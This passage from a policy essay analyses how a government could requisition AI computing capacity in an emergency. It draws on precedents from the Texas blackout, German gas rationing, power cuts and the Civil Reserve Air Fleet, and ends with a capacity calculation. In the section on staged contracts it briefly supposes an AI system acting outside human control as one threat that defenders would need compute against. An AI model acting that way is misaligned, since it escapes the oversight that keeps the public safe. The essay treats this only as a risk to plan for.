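The grading itself is open to question. The Asia Business Daily's *309 National Information Resources Service Systems Restored After Fire* reports that the government favored Grades 1 and 2 partly because they have the most users. Users are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of the harm from losing a service. Losing a system that a few hundred dispatchers use to send ambulances could do more harm than losing a portal where a million people print certificates they could do without for a month.

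### How Texas cut off its own fuel

A ranking of critical services can fail because it leaves one out, even if it ranks the others sensibly. In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power stations across Texas, and the state's grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to disconnect customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages. These figures come from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the report of an inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, the body that sets grid standards.

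The utilities' plans spared critical customers such as hospitals and police stations, but most of the gas production and processing facilities that the inquiry surveyed were not on the critical lists. When utilities cut power to some of these facilities, the facilities stopped sending gas to power stations, which then generated less electricity. An AI inventory would have to find hidden dependencies like this one.

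Some gas suppliers had not been eligible to register as critical, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Texas Establishes First of Its Kind Designation of Natural Gas Facilities* (2021). The wording of the application form may have discouraged others. ERCOT decided how much power to cut and the utilities decided where, but ERCOT did not anticipate that the cuts would reduce the fuel supply to power plants. A government would be in ERCOT's position if it ordered a cloud company to free a third of its accelerators and let the company choose where to cut.

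The missing registrations made the blackout worse but did not start it. Loss of power caused 23.5% of the fall in gas production. That figure includes outages from power lines brought down by the weather, and FERC and NERC could not determine how much came from deliberate cuts. Freezing and other direct effects of the weather caused 58% of the fall. Of the gas-fired generating units that had fuel problems, 60% had them before ERCOT ordered the first cut.

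Protecting many customers also made it difficult to rotate the outages. Utilities were supposed to disconnect neighborhoods in turn so that nobody went without power for long. But besides sparing critical customers, they had to reserve at least a quarter of demand for an automatic system that disconnects customers in the last seconds before a collapse, which left few circuits to rotate. If an official protects most critical workloads in an AI emergency, the same few unprotected ones will likewise stay off the whole time, and harm that would have been mild for a day may become severe.

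Texas then had to decide how much to add to the list. The state has more than 250,000 oil and gas wells. In a letter included in the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Comments Received Regarding Proposed Tiering of Natural Gas Critical Customers* (2021), an industry association warned that utilities could not keep power flowing to all the critical facilities. The first version of the new rule nevertheless covered gas wells that produced as little as 15,000 cubic feet a day. In 2022 the commission raised the threshold to 250,000 cubic feet a day, according to Baker Botts' *Texas RRC Amends Rule On Critical Designation Of Natural Gas Infrastructure* (2022). The shorter list still covered 78.4% of the state's gas production, or about 24.5 billion cubic feet a day. The commission put the needs of all gas-fired power stations at 15 billion and peak demand for gas during the storm at 9 billion, which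 together come to nearly all of the production covered.

The commission also removed certain oil projects that used more energy as electricity than they produced as gas. This test is a simple version of the ratio, comparing what a facility contributes with what it takes from the scarce supply. An equivalent test for AI would be whether an agent that maintains a bank's servers saves more computing capacity than it uses.

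### Inflated claims, old lists and lobbying

Officials depend on organizations to describe their own importance, and organizations are likely to describe it in the way that benefits them. When a critical label brings only protection, almost everyone will want it, as with the criticality tags inside one company. Before the German winter, the glass, steel, pharmaceutical and chemical industries all argued publicly for their gas supply, according to Rappler. Klaus Müller, the head of the regulator, replied that it could not classify every business as systemically important and gave chocolate biscuits as an example of something less than critical, Reuters (2022) reported.

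Organizations may avoid being labeled critical if the label brings duties. Texas required critical gas facilities to prepare their equipment for winter. According to *Texas regulator closes gas-winterization loophole* (Chapa and Chediak, 2021), critics said a draft of the rule would have let any operator avoid this duty by paying $150. The state regulator replied that the $150 was only an application fee and that it could refuse applications. Its final rule barred the most important facilities from applying for an exemption.

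If the share of capacity labeled critical rises soon after the government promises to spare critical services, some operators may be inflating their claims. The government could give each sector a fixed number of protected accelerators and let its members rank their workloads within that limit. A hospital group that could not protect both its stroke software and its note-taking program would have to show which it needs more. The government could also attach a modest duty to the label, such as an annual test with the AI switched off, which would discourage false claims and show how well the fallback works. Officials would still have to look for critical services that had not applied, since a small ambulance company may never have heard of the list.

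Using an existing legal category to decide which services to protect is a related mistake. The Bundesnetzagentur doubted that Germany's category of critical infrastructure was suitable for rationing gas, because legislators had defined it broadly for computer security. Some of the businesses in it hardly needed gas. Many organizations classed as critical infrastructure will likewise not depend on accelerators, and protecting their AI would waste capacity.

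Lists also go out of date, and an emergency can make them unavailable. South Korean officials first counted 647 systems affected by the NIRS fire. They corrected this to 709 only after restoring the internal system that kept track of the others, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. The number of Grade 1 systems also rose to 40, from the 36 implied on September 30, when officials said the 21 restored systems were 58.3% of the total.

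An official can check whether the list is out of date before an emergency by calling a sample of the organizations on it and asking which model and cloud they use now. If a tenth of the answers differ from the list, a tenth of the protected accelerators may be the wrong ones. Cloud companies' billing records could flag most changes automatically. If entries expired when nobody renewed them, a hospital could lose its protection through a missed email. A safer rule would keep the protection for a while after a missed renewal and require someone to telephone the hospital.

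Lobbying is harder to separate from useful information, because the people who know most about a service usually work for it. Gas producers, pipeline companies and utilities gave Texas inconsistent advice about which facilities belonged in the top tier, and each had some relevant knowledge. A regional bakery that nobody could replace, an example the German regulator considered, would also appear to be lobbying if it asked for special treatment.

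If a workload moves up the ranking without new evidence about the harm from losing it, its fallback or its links to other services, that is a sign that officials have given in to pressure. A cluster of exceptions in industries with large trade associations is another sign. Officials can make such pressure less effective by setting the criteria before anyone knows who would lose capacity, asking every applicant for the same evidence, and recording the reasons for each exception. They could publish the criteria and the number of exceptions in each sector, but keep secret who received them so that attackers don't find out.

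### Who should decide

The provider, the company that operates the chips, can act within minutes and knows which chips it can free. But it knows little about what happens to a patient when a program stops, and it has commercial interests. Microsoft reasonably put Teams in its top tier in 2020 because remote workers depended on it, but a company that ranks its own product alongside ambulance dispatch will attract suspicion even when the ranking is right. If several providers each made their own ranking, a hospital's protection would also depend on which cloud it used.

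A sector regulator can better estimate harm. A health regulator can find out whether hospitals have staff who read scans at night, and a banking supervisor can test whether the older fraud rules still work. Neither can easily compare a bank with a hospital, and each would tend to defend its own sector. If every regulator could exempt workloads without limit, there might be no computing capacity left to take.

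Only a central authority can compare sectors and take public responsibility for the result. Its weakness is a lack of information, as the German regulator's reliance on equal percentage cuts shows. It also needs trained staff. By March 2022 the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, had trained 65 specialists for its gas crisis team and another 65 for electricity, who could work in shifts from a control room with its own power and water. It had also rehearsed a gas shortage in 2018. No comparable team seems to exist for computing capacity.

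Texas law now has regulators designate the critical gas facilities and leaves utilities to choose among them as circumstances require, according to FindLaw's *Critical Natural Gas Facilities and Entities*. In its *Guidance Document for Power Delivery and Restoration During Energy Emergencies*, the Public Utility Commission of Texas suggests priority tiers but does not make them mandatory, and warns that critical status does not guarantee uninterrupted power. This discretion lets a utility respond to a broken line that no regulator foresaw, but two utilities may treat identical facilities differently.

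For accelerators, the best division of responsibility probably changes as the emergency goes on. Sector regulators should estimate beforehand how much harm would result from interrupting each workload for an hour, a day and a week. The central authority should check these estimates against one another, combine them into one list and decide how much capacity to take. In the first hour there is no time for discussion, so the provider should follow the list as written unless the chips are unusable or a removal would clearly endanger life. It should report each departure from the list at once. By the end of the first day, the central authority should have heard from the regulators about unexpected failures and begun to revise the order.

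In the United States, the government could impose such a list through an allocation directive under the Defense Production Act. Whatever instrument a government used, hospitals and other customers would need a phone line staffed at night, and whoever answered would need the authority to restore a workload immediately and review the case afterward. Restoring first is safer because wrongly refusing a hospital could kill a patient, while losing 20 accelerators for an hour would hardly affect the defenders.

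## How much can be taken before consent fails

Even an official who has ranked every critical service correctly may have to take less computing capacity than would be best, because the public, the companies or a court will not accept more. People who lose their AI notice on the first day, and reporters can find them. If the defense works, nobody can name the people the attack would have hurt. The government may also have to keep its evidence of the threat secret.

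The invented curves from the start, with total harm *H*(*x*) = 50*x*² and total benefit *B*(*x*) = 40*x* − 30*x*², can show how much this matters. The best share to take was 25%. Suppose people see all the harm but only a fraction *v* of the benefit, and turn against the order when the harm they see exceeds the benefit they see. Setting 50*x*² equal to *v*(40*x* − 30*x*²) gives the highest share they will accept:

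*p* = 40*v* / (50 + 30*v*).

If they see half the benefit, they accept up to 31%, and the government can still take the best share. If they see a quarter, they accept only 17%. They accept less than the best share when they see less than about 38% of the benefit, as is quite likely on the first day, before the defenders have achieved anything.

### Power cuts and public tolerance

Nobody has measured how people react when a government takes computing capacity they use, so the best evidence comes from electricity. In October 2019 the Californian utility PG&E cut power to large areas during dangerous weather so that its lines would not start wildfires. The first cut affected more than 730,000 customers. The cases are comparable because a government taking accelerators would also impose a definite loss to prevent one that might not happen.

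Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) surveyed Californians soon afterward and compared people who had lost power with similar people nearby who had not. Of those who lost power, 44% completely distrusted their utility, compared with 32% of the others. When the researchers asked why the power had gone off, 53% of those who answered mentioned the weather or fire, 28% mentioned negligence or corruption at PG&E, and only about 1% mentioned negligence or corruption in government.

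On average, the respondents said they were willing to live without electricity for about nine days to reduce the risk of fire, while more than half of those cut off had lost it for less than three. They didn't have to act on their answers, and PG&E was already bankrupt and unpopular. Still, the answers suggest that consent depends on who imposes the loss as well as on its size. A cloud company that carried out a government order might get most of the blame for it, and a government that expected this could be tempted to take too much computing capacity.

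South Africa's power cuts lasted far longer. Its state-owned utility, Eskom, has struggled to meet demand since 2007. In March 2023, cuts exceeded ten hours a day. Engineering News' *Blackouts may cause South Africa’s ANC to lose 24% of its voters* reported on a poll of 1,517 registered voters that month. Among those who backed the governing African National Congress (ANC), 24% said they would stop voting for it if the cuts continued, and another 41% were reconsidering. The Mail & Guardian reported that an internal ANC survey also found that the party's support fell as the cuts intensified.

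Harvard International Review's *Power-Hungry* reports that the ANC lost its 30-year majority in May 2024, even though the power cuts had stopped more than 48 days before the vote. The pause may have come too late to restore trust. TechCentral reported that an official had to deny that it was an election tactic. However, unemployment was above 32% and voters had other complaints, so nobody can tell how many votes the ANC lost because of the cuts. The party had also won several elections since the cuts began, so tolerance seems to have worn away over years. This is weak evidence about an order lasting a week, but a warning about one that a government keeps renewing.

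People also react to how a government treats those who lose. Wiese and Van der Westhuizen's *Impact of planned power outages (load shedding) on consumers in developing countries* found that South Africans who blamed someone for power cuts responded with anger and frustration. Healy and Malhotra's *Random Events, Economic Losses, and Retrospective Voting* found that US voters punish the president's party for economic damage from tornadoes, but apparently only where the government has not declared a disaster. Quick help for evicted customers might similarly protect consent, though people may be less forgiving of a loss the government chose to impose.

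The number of people affected matters too, and it depends on how an operator makes the cut. *Smart Power Limits* (Reguant and Wagner, 2026) compares ordinary blackouts with a cap on each household's power, using data from more than a million Spanish households. A cap can save as much electricity while affecting fewer households, because a few heavy users account for much of the demand.

The same could be true of a cloud. Suppose 90 customers use one accelerator each and ten use 31 each, for a total of 400, and the operator needs to free 80. Switching off customers at random would affect about 20 of them. Capping everyone at 23 accelerators would affect only the ten large customers, who would lose eight each. An equal percentage cut would affect all 100. A cap affects fewer customers than random shutoffs whenever those above the cap lose more on average (here eight) than the average customer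 uses (here four). Before applying a cap, the operator would have to check whether any of the large customers supplies hospitals.

### Compensation, contract claims and the courts

Under American law, the companies that operate the chips would get compensation more easily than the customers they cut off. The Defense Production Act does not require a company to accept less than fair market value, according to Baker, but it is unclear how to set that value in an emergency. The order would raise the price. If an accelerator rented for $3 an hour before the order and $9 after it, holding 100,000 of them for 30 days would cost $216 million at the old price and $648 million at the new one.

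An evicted customer would probably receive no compensation. The Act's liability shield protects the cloud company even if a court later finds the order invalid. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, but the Supreme Court read this narrowly in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). The government had requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, and a firm with a contract to buy some of that steel sought compensation. The Court refused because the government had prevented the contract from being carried out but had not taken the contract itself. A hospital that lost rented accelerators would be in much the same position, unless Congress voted money for it.

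Baker doubts that the Act's protection covers tort claims, such as a claim that a company's carelessness injured someone. A patient's family might be able to sue a cloud company that cut off a hospital without warning. The risk of a lawsuit gives the company a good reason to warn hospitals, but also a reason to delay the cutoff until someone promises to cover such claims. In 2020 some manufacturers seem to have put off making protective equipment until Congress clarified their liability.

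Federal district courts can suspend orders made under the Act. Baker expects at least six kinds of challenge: that the order does not serve national defense, that it departs from the Act or its regulations, that it violates the First, Fourth or Fifth Amendment, or that the power has lapsed through disuse. The national defense challenge looks weak because, as Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* recounts, the definition of national defense now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The government would be more likely to lose if it had skipped a required finding. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that an AI company might challenge an order in court.

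Courts have more time to block a long order than a short one. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, a district judge ruled against him after three weeks and the Supreme Court after eight. Truman had relied on his own constitutional powers, so an order under the Act would have a stronger legal basis.

A government could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on terms with companies beforehand. Baker notes that the executive branch appears not to have used the Act's allocation power since the Korean War, except to designate aircraft for a reserve fleet that airlines join by contract.

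### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet consists of aircraft that American airlines promise to the military for emergencies. *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet and Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm* (Chenoweth, 1993) traces the fleet to delays in signing contracts with airlines at the start of the Korean War. The airlines keep their aircraft and crews, and the military decides which missions they fly. In a full call-up, the fleet could provide more than 90% of the Air Force's passenger capability and more than 30% of its cargo capability, according to GAO's *Military Airlift* (1992).

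The military can call up the fleet in three stages, each of which includes the one before it. The aircraft counts below are Chenoweth's for July 1990, and the purposes come from the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*.

| Stage | Purpose | Aircraft | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Regional crises and disaster relief | 38 | 24 hours |
| II | A major war | 187 | 24 hours |
| III | National mobilization | 506 | 48 hours |

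Airlines join mainly for the peacetime business. The military reserves much of its routine passenger and cargo traffic for members, and gives more of it to airlines that pledge more useful aircraft. The international part of this business was worth about $536 million in 1990. To join the international section, an airline must pledge at least 30% of its suitable passenger aircraft and 15% of its suitable cargo aircraft. When the military calls them up, it pays for flights at rates fixed in advance.

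The government has activated the fleet three times. The first activation, for the Gulf War, began with Stage I in August 1990 and reached Stage II in January 1991, when the military could use up to 116 long-range aircraft. It lasted until May 24, 1991, and airlines flew 5,460 missions at a cost of $1.4 billion, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *August 17, 1990*. The second, for the Iraq war in February 2003, involved 47 passenger and 31 cargo aircraft, according to NDTV's *In Rare Crisis Measure, US Mobilizes Commercial Airlines For Afghan Evacuation*. The third, in August 2021, used 18 aircraft to help evacuate Afghanistan. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they flew from bases elsewhere in the region, not from Kabul.

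These were small shares of what the airlines had pledged. The 116 aircraft in 1991 were 23% of the fleet, and the 18 in 2021 were 4% of the 450 that ALPA, a pilots' union, counted as available that month. The government has never used Stage III, the only stage that Chenoweth expected to disrupt airlines' normal operations significantly. The fleet's record is therefore good evidence that companies will give up a little capacity on terms they know, but it shows almost nothing about how they or their customers would react to losing a lot.

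Airlines worried that rivals would take their customers while their aircraft were away. The military tried to limit that risk by calling up only a few aircraft from any one airline in Stage I. When it considered hiring foreign aircraft in late 1990, member airlines said they would prefer a Stage II call-up, but after the Christmas season. The burden was still uneven, with six of the more than 25 participating airlines flying half of the missions.

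Airlines also complained that they earned nothing when aircraft stood idle after being called up, because the military paid only for completed missions. LMI, a research organization that studied the operation for the Pentagon, found that the military had not necessarily needed every aircraft in a stage. A new contract later guaranteed payment for eight hours a day for up to 30 days, whether or not the aircraft flew. The first activation does not seem to have driven many airlines away, since airlines still pledged 476 aircraft in July 1993.

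### A staged contract for AI capacity

An AI company could pledge accelerators in a similar way. Stage I might release a tenth of its research capacity, Stage II most of the rest, and Stage III capacity from ordinary live services. The contract, like an order, would have to specify purposes as well as amounts. It should also let the government call up a chosen number of accelerators without taking a whole stage.

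The Gulf War revealed two mistakes that such a contract could repeat. European allies had already agreed to lend airliners to the United States, but only for the defense of Europe, so those agreements did not apply. A pledge that covered only cyberattacks might likewise not apply to an AI system acting outside human control. The second mistake was that aircraft for carrying the wounded were available only in Stage III, the last stage, and when the operation began, only one prototype existed of the kit that turned an airliner into a hospital ward. A contract for AI chips would repeat this mistake if it left the best-connected chips until the last stage, or if the defensive model had never been tested on the company's machines.

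The payment terms would need to be more generous than those the airlines got. Data centers can rent out accelerators around the clock, so guaranteed payment for eight hours a day would cover a third of the lost rent. For 10,000 accelerators at $3 an hour, that would be $7.2 million of the $21.6 million lost over 30 days. Peacetime government business would also be a weaker reward for AI companies than for airlines, because AI companies can hardly meet existing demand. They might want a regular fee for staying ready.

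The airlines' fear of losing customers applies only partly to AI providers. Passengers choose an airline for each trip, whereas a company that moves its AI to another provider may never come back. But as long as chips are scarce, the provider can rent them to someone else when the government returns them. If the contract took the same share from every provider at once, none would lose customers to a rival, but evicted customers, including hospitals and banks, would have nowhere to go.

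Carnegie Endowment's *Government Intervention in Extremis* found no precedent for a government taking over a cloud provider. It recommends agreeing in advance on what would trigger and end an intervention, deciding who bears which liabilities, and holding joint exercises. An agreed end matters especially for consent, since South Africans seem to have lost patience with power cuts that kept returning.

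A contract for defense should have a counterpart for civilian services. The US Department of Transportation can use aircraft outside the reserve fleet to keep vital parts of the economy running. An AI company could promise hospitals and payment systems a minimum number of accelerators that the government could not call up at any stage. Both promises would need regular review, because a reserve depends on the industry that supplies it. Aviation Week's *USAF* reported in November 2026 that a shortage of new widebody aircraft could weaken the reserve fleet.

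### From 100 units to the amount a government can take

The calculation below starts with 100 units of nominal compute in one country and estimates how much a government could take for a month, with a day's notice and without stopping any service. Every input is an assumption, and only two have much evidence behind them. The share used for research is based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures, and the share freed by lowering the quality of service is based on Microsoft's search engine and the power-saving trials.

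| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units used for research and training | 25 | 40 | 55 |
| Units used for ordinary services | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Units used for critical services | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Share of research that can stop | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Share that critical services must keep | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| Share of ordinary services' capacity freed by poorer service | 10% | 20% | 35% |
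| Share of freed chips that defenders can use | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| Political ceiling, in units | 5 | 20 | 40 |

The middle case works as follows.

1. Pausing 80% of research frees 32 of its 40 units.
2. Critical services keep 13.5 of their 15 units and release 1.5.
3. Running ordinary services in a poorer form frees 9 of their 45 units.
4. That makes 42.5 units. Defenders can use 70% of them, or about 30.
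5. The political ceiling allows only 20.

In the low case, defenders could use 10 units, but the ceiling allows 5. In the high case, they could use 55, but the ceiling allows 40. The ceilings are guesses, and the high one has no comparable precedent to support it. The low one is close to the share of pledged aircraft that the military used in 2021. The middle one matches Germany's 20% cut in gas use, although prices caused much of that cut.

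The next table varies one assumption at a time in the middle case, from its low value to its high one. When research or critical services use more units, ordinary services use fewer, and vice versa, so the total stays the same.

| Assumption changed | Units before the ceiling | Units the government can take |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that defenders can use | 21 to 36 | 20 |
| Units used for research | 23 to 36 | 20 |
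| Research that can stop | 24 to 33 | 20 |
| Capacity freed by poorer service | 27 to 34 | 20 |
| Share that critical services must keep | 29 to 31 | 20 |
| Units used for critical services | 29 to 30 | 20 |
| Political ceiling | 30 | 5 to 30 |

When the assumptions are changed one at a time, only the ceiling on how much the public will accept changes the result. If the public accepted more than 30 units, the share of chips that defenders can use would become the most important assumption. Nobody has published a figure for how much capacity critical services use, but that amount hardly matters here because the government is not yet stopping ordinary services to make room.

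A single ceiling probably makes the result look worse than it is. In all three cases, pausing research would free enough usable chips on its own to reach the ceiling (7.5 units against a ceiling of 5, 22 against 20, and 42 against 40). A government that started with research would take nothing from patients or shoppers, so resistance would come mainly from the AI companies, their investors and the courts. The companies might accept a pause that applied equally to their rivals. If the government instead cut every customer's capacity by the same percentage, it might reach the public's limit well before 20 units.

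### Would a grave threat remove the ceiling?

One could object that the limit on how much can be taken applies only in ordinary politics. If an attack threatened to shut down every hospital in the country, the defense would protect the same patients who lost their AI, and people would accept almost any sacrifice.

As a rough test, taking the AI from hospitals would save lives there only if it lowered the probability of a complete shutdown by more than the share of a shutdown's harm that comes from losing the AI alone. If that share is a tenth, the probability would have to fall by more than ten percentage points, and if it is half, by more than 50. A large enough threat can meet either condition, provided the extra chips would lower the probability by that much.

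The objection is therefore right that a grave threat can justify taking more, but it is less convincing about consent, which depends on people believing in the threat and in the government's response to it. People who believe in both during a visible attack may doubt them two weeks later, when the defenders have contained it. The Supreme Court also refused to let Truman keep the steel mills, even though the country was at war.

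There is also a physical limit. In the middle case, if there were no political ceiling, the government could take about 30 units without stopping any service. Stopping all research and every ordinary service as well would bring the total to about 61. To get more, it would need chips that critical services rely on, or chips that the defenders cannot yet use.

### Does growing dependence lower the ceiling each year?

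The opposite objection is that any ceiling estimated now will soon be too high. As banks retire their old fraud rules and hospitals cut their night staff, taking an accelerator will do more harm, and more voters will know someone who was hurt.

The size of this effect depends on which uses the critical services displace. Suppose critical services grow from 15 to 35 of the 100 units in the middle case. The amount that can be taken before reaching the ceiling falls from 30 units to 28 if they replace ordinary services, or to 20 if they replace research. Research still took most of Anthropic's computing budget in early 2026, so the larger fall has probably not happened there yet, but it could if AI companies start spending most of their capacity on serving customers.

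Dependence would also reduce what a government could get by stopping ordinary services. If 20 units had moved from ordinary to critical services, the capacity available without a political ceiling would fall from 61 units to 48. The government would lose most of its room for action in the worst emergencies, when it would want the most capacity.

The government could take more computing capacity even if the ceiling on its share fell. If the country's capacity doubled to 200 units while the ceiling fell from 20% to 15%, the government could take 30 units instead of 20. Whether that gave the defenders an advantage would depend on how much their attackers' capacity had grown. Regulators can also reduce dependence on AI computing by making hospitals and banks keep working fallbacks, which would reduce the harm from an order to give up capacity and probably make people more willing to accept one.
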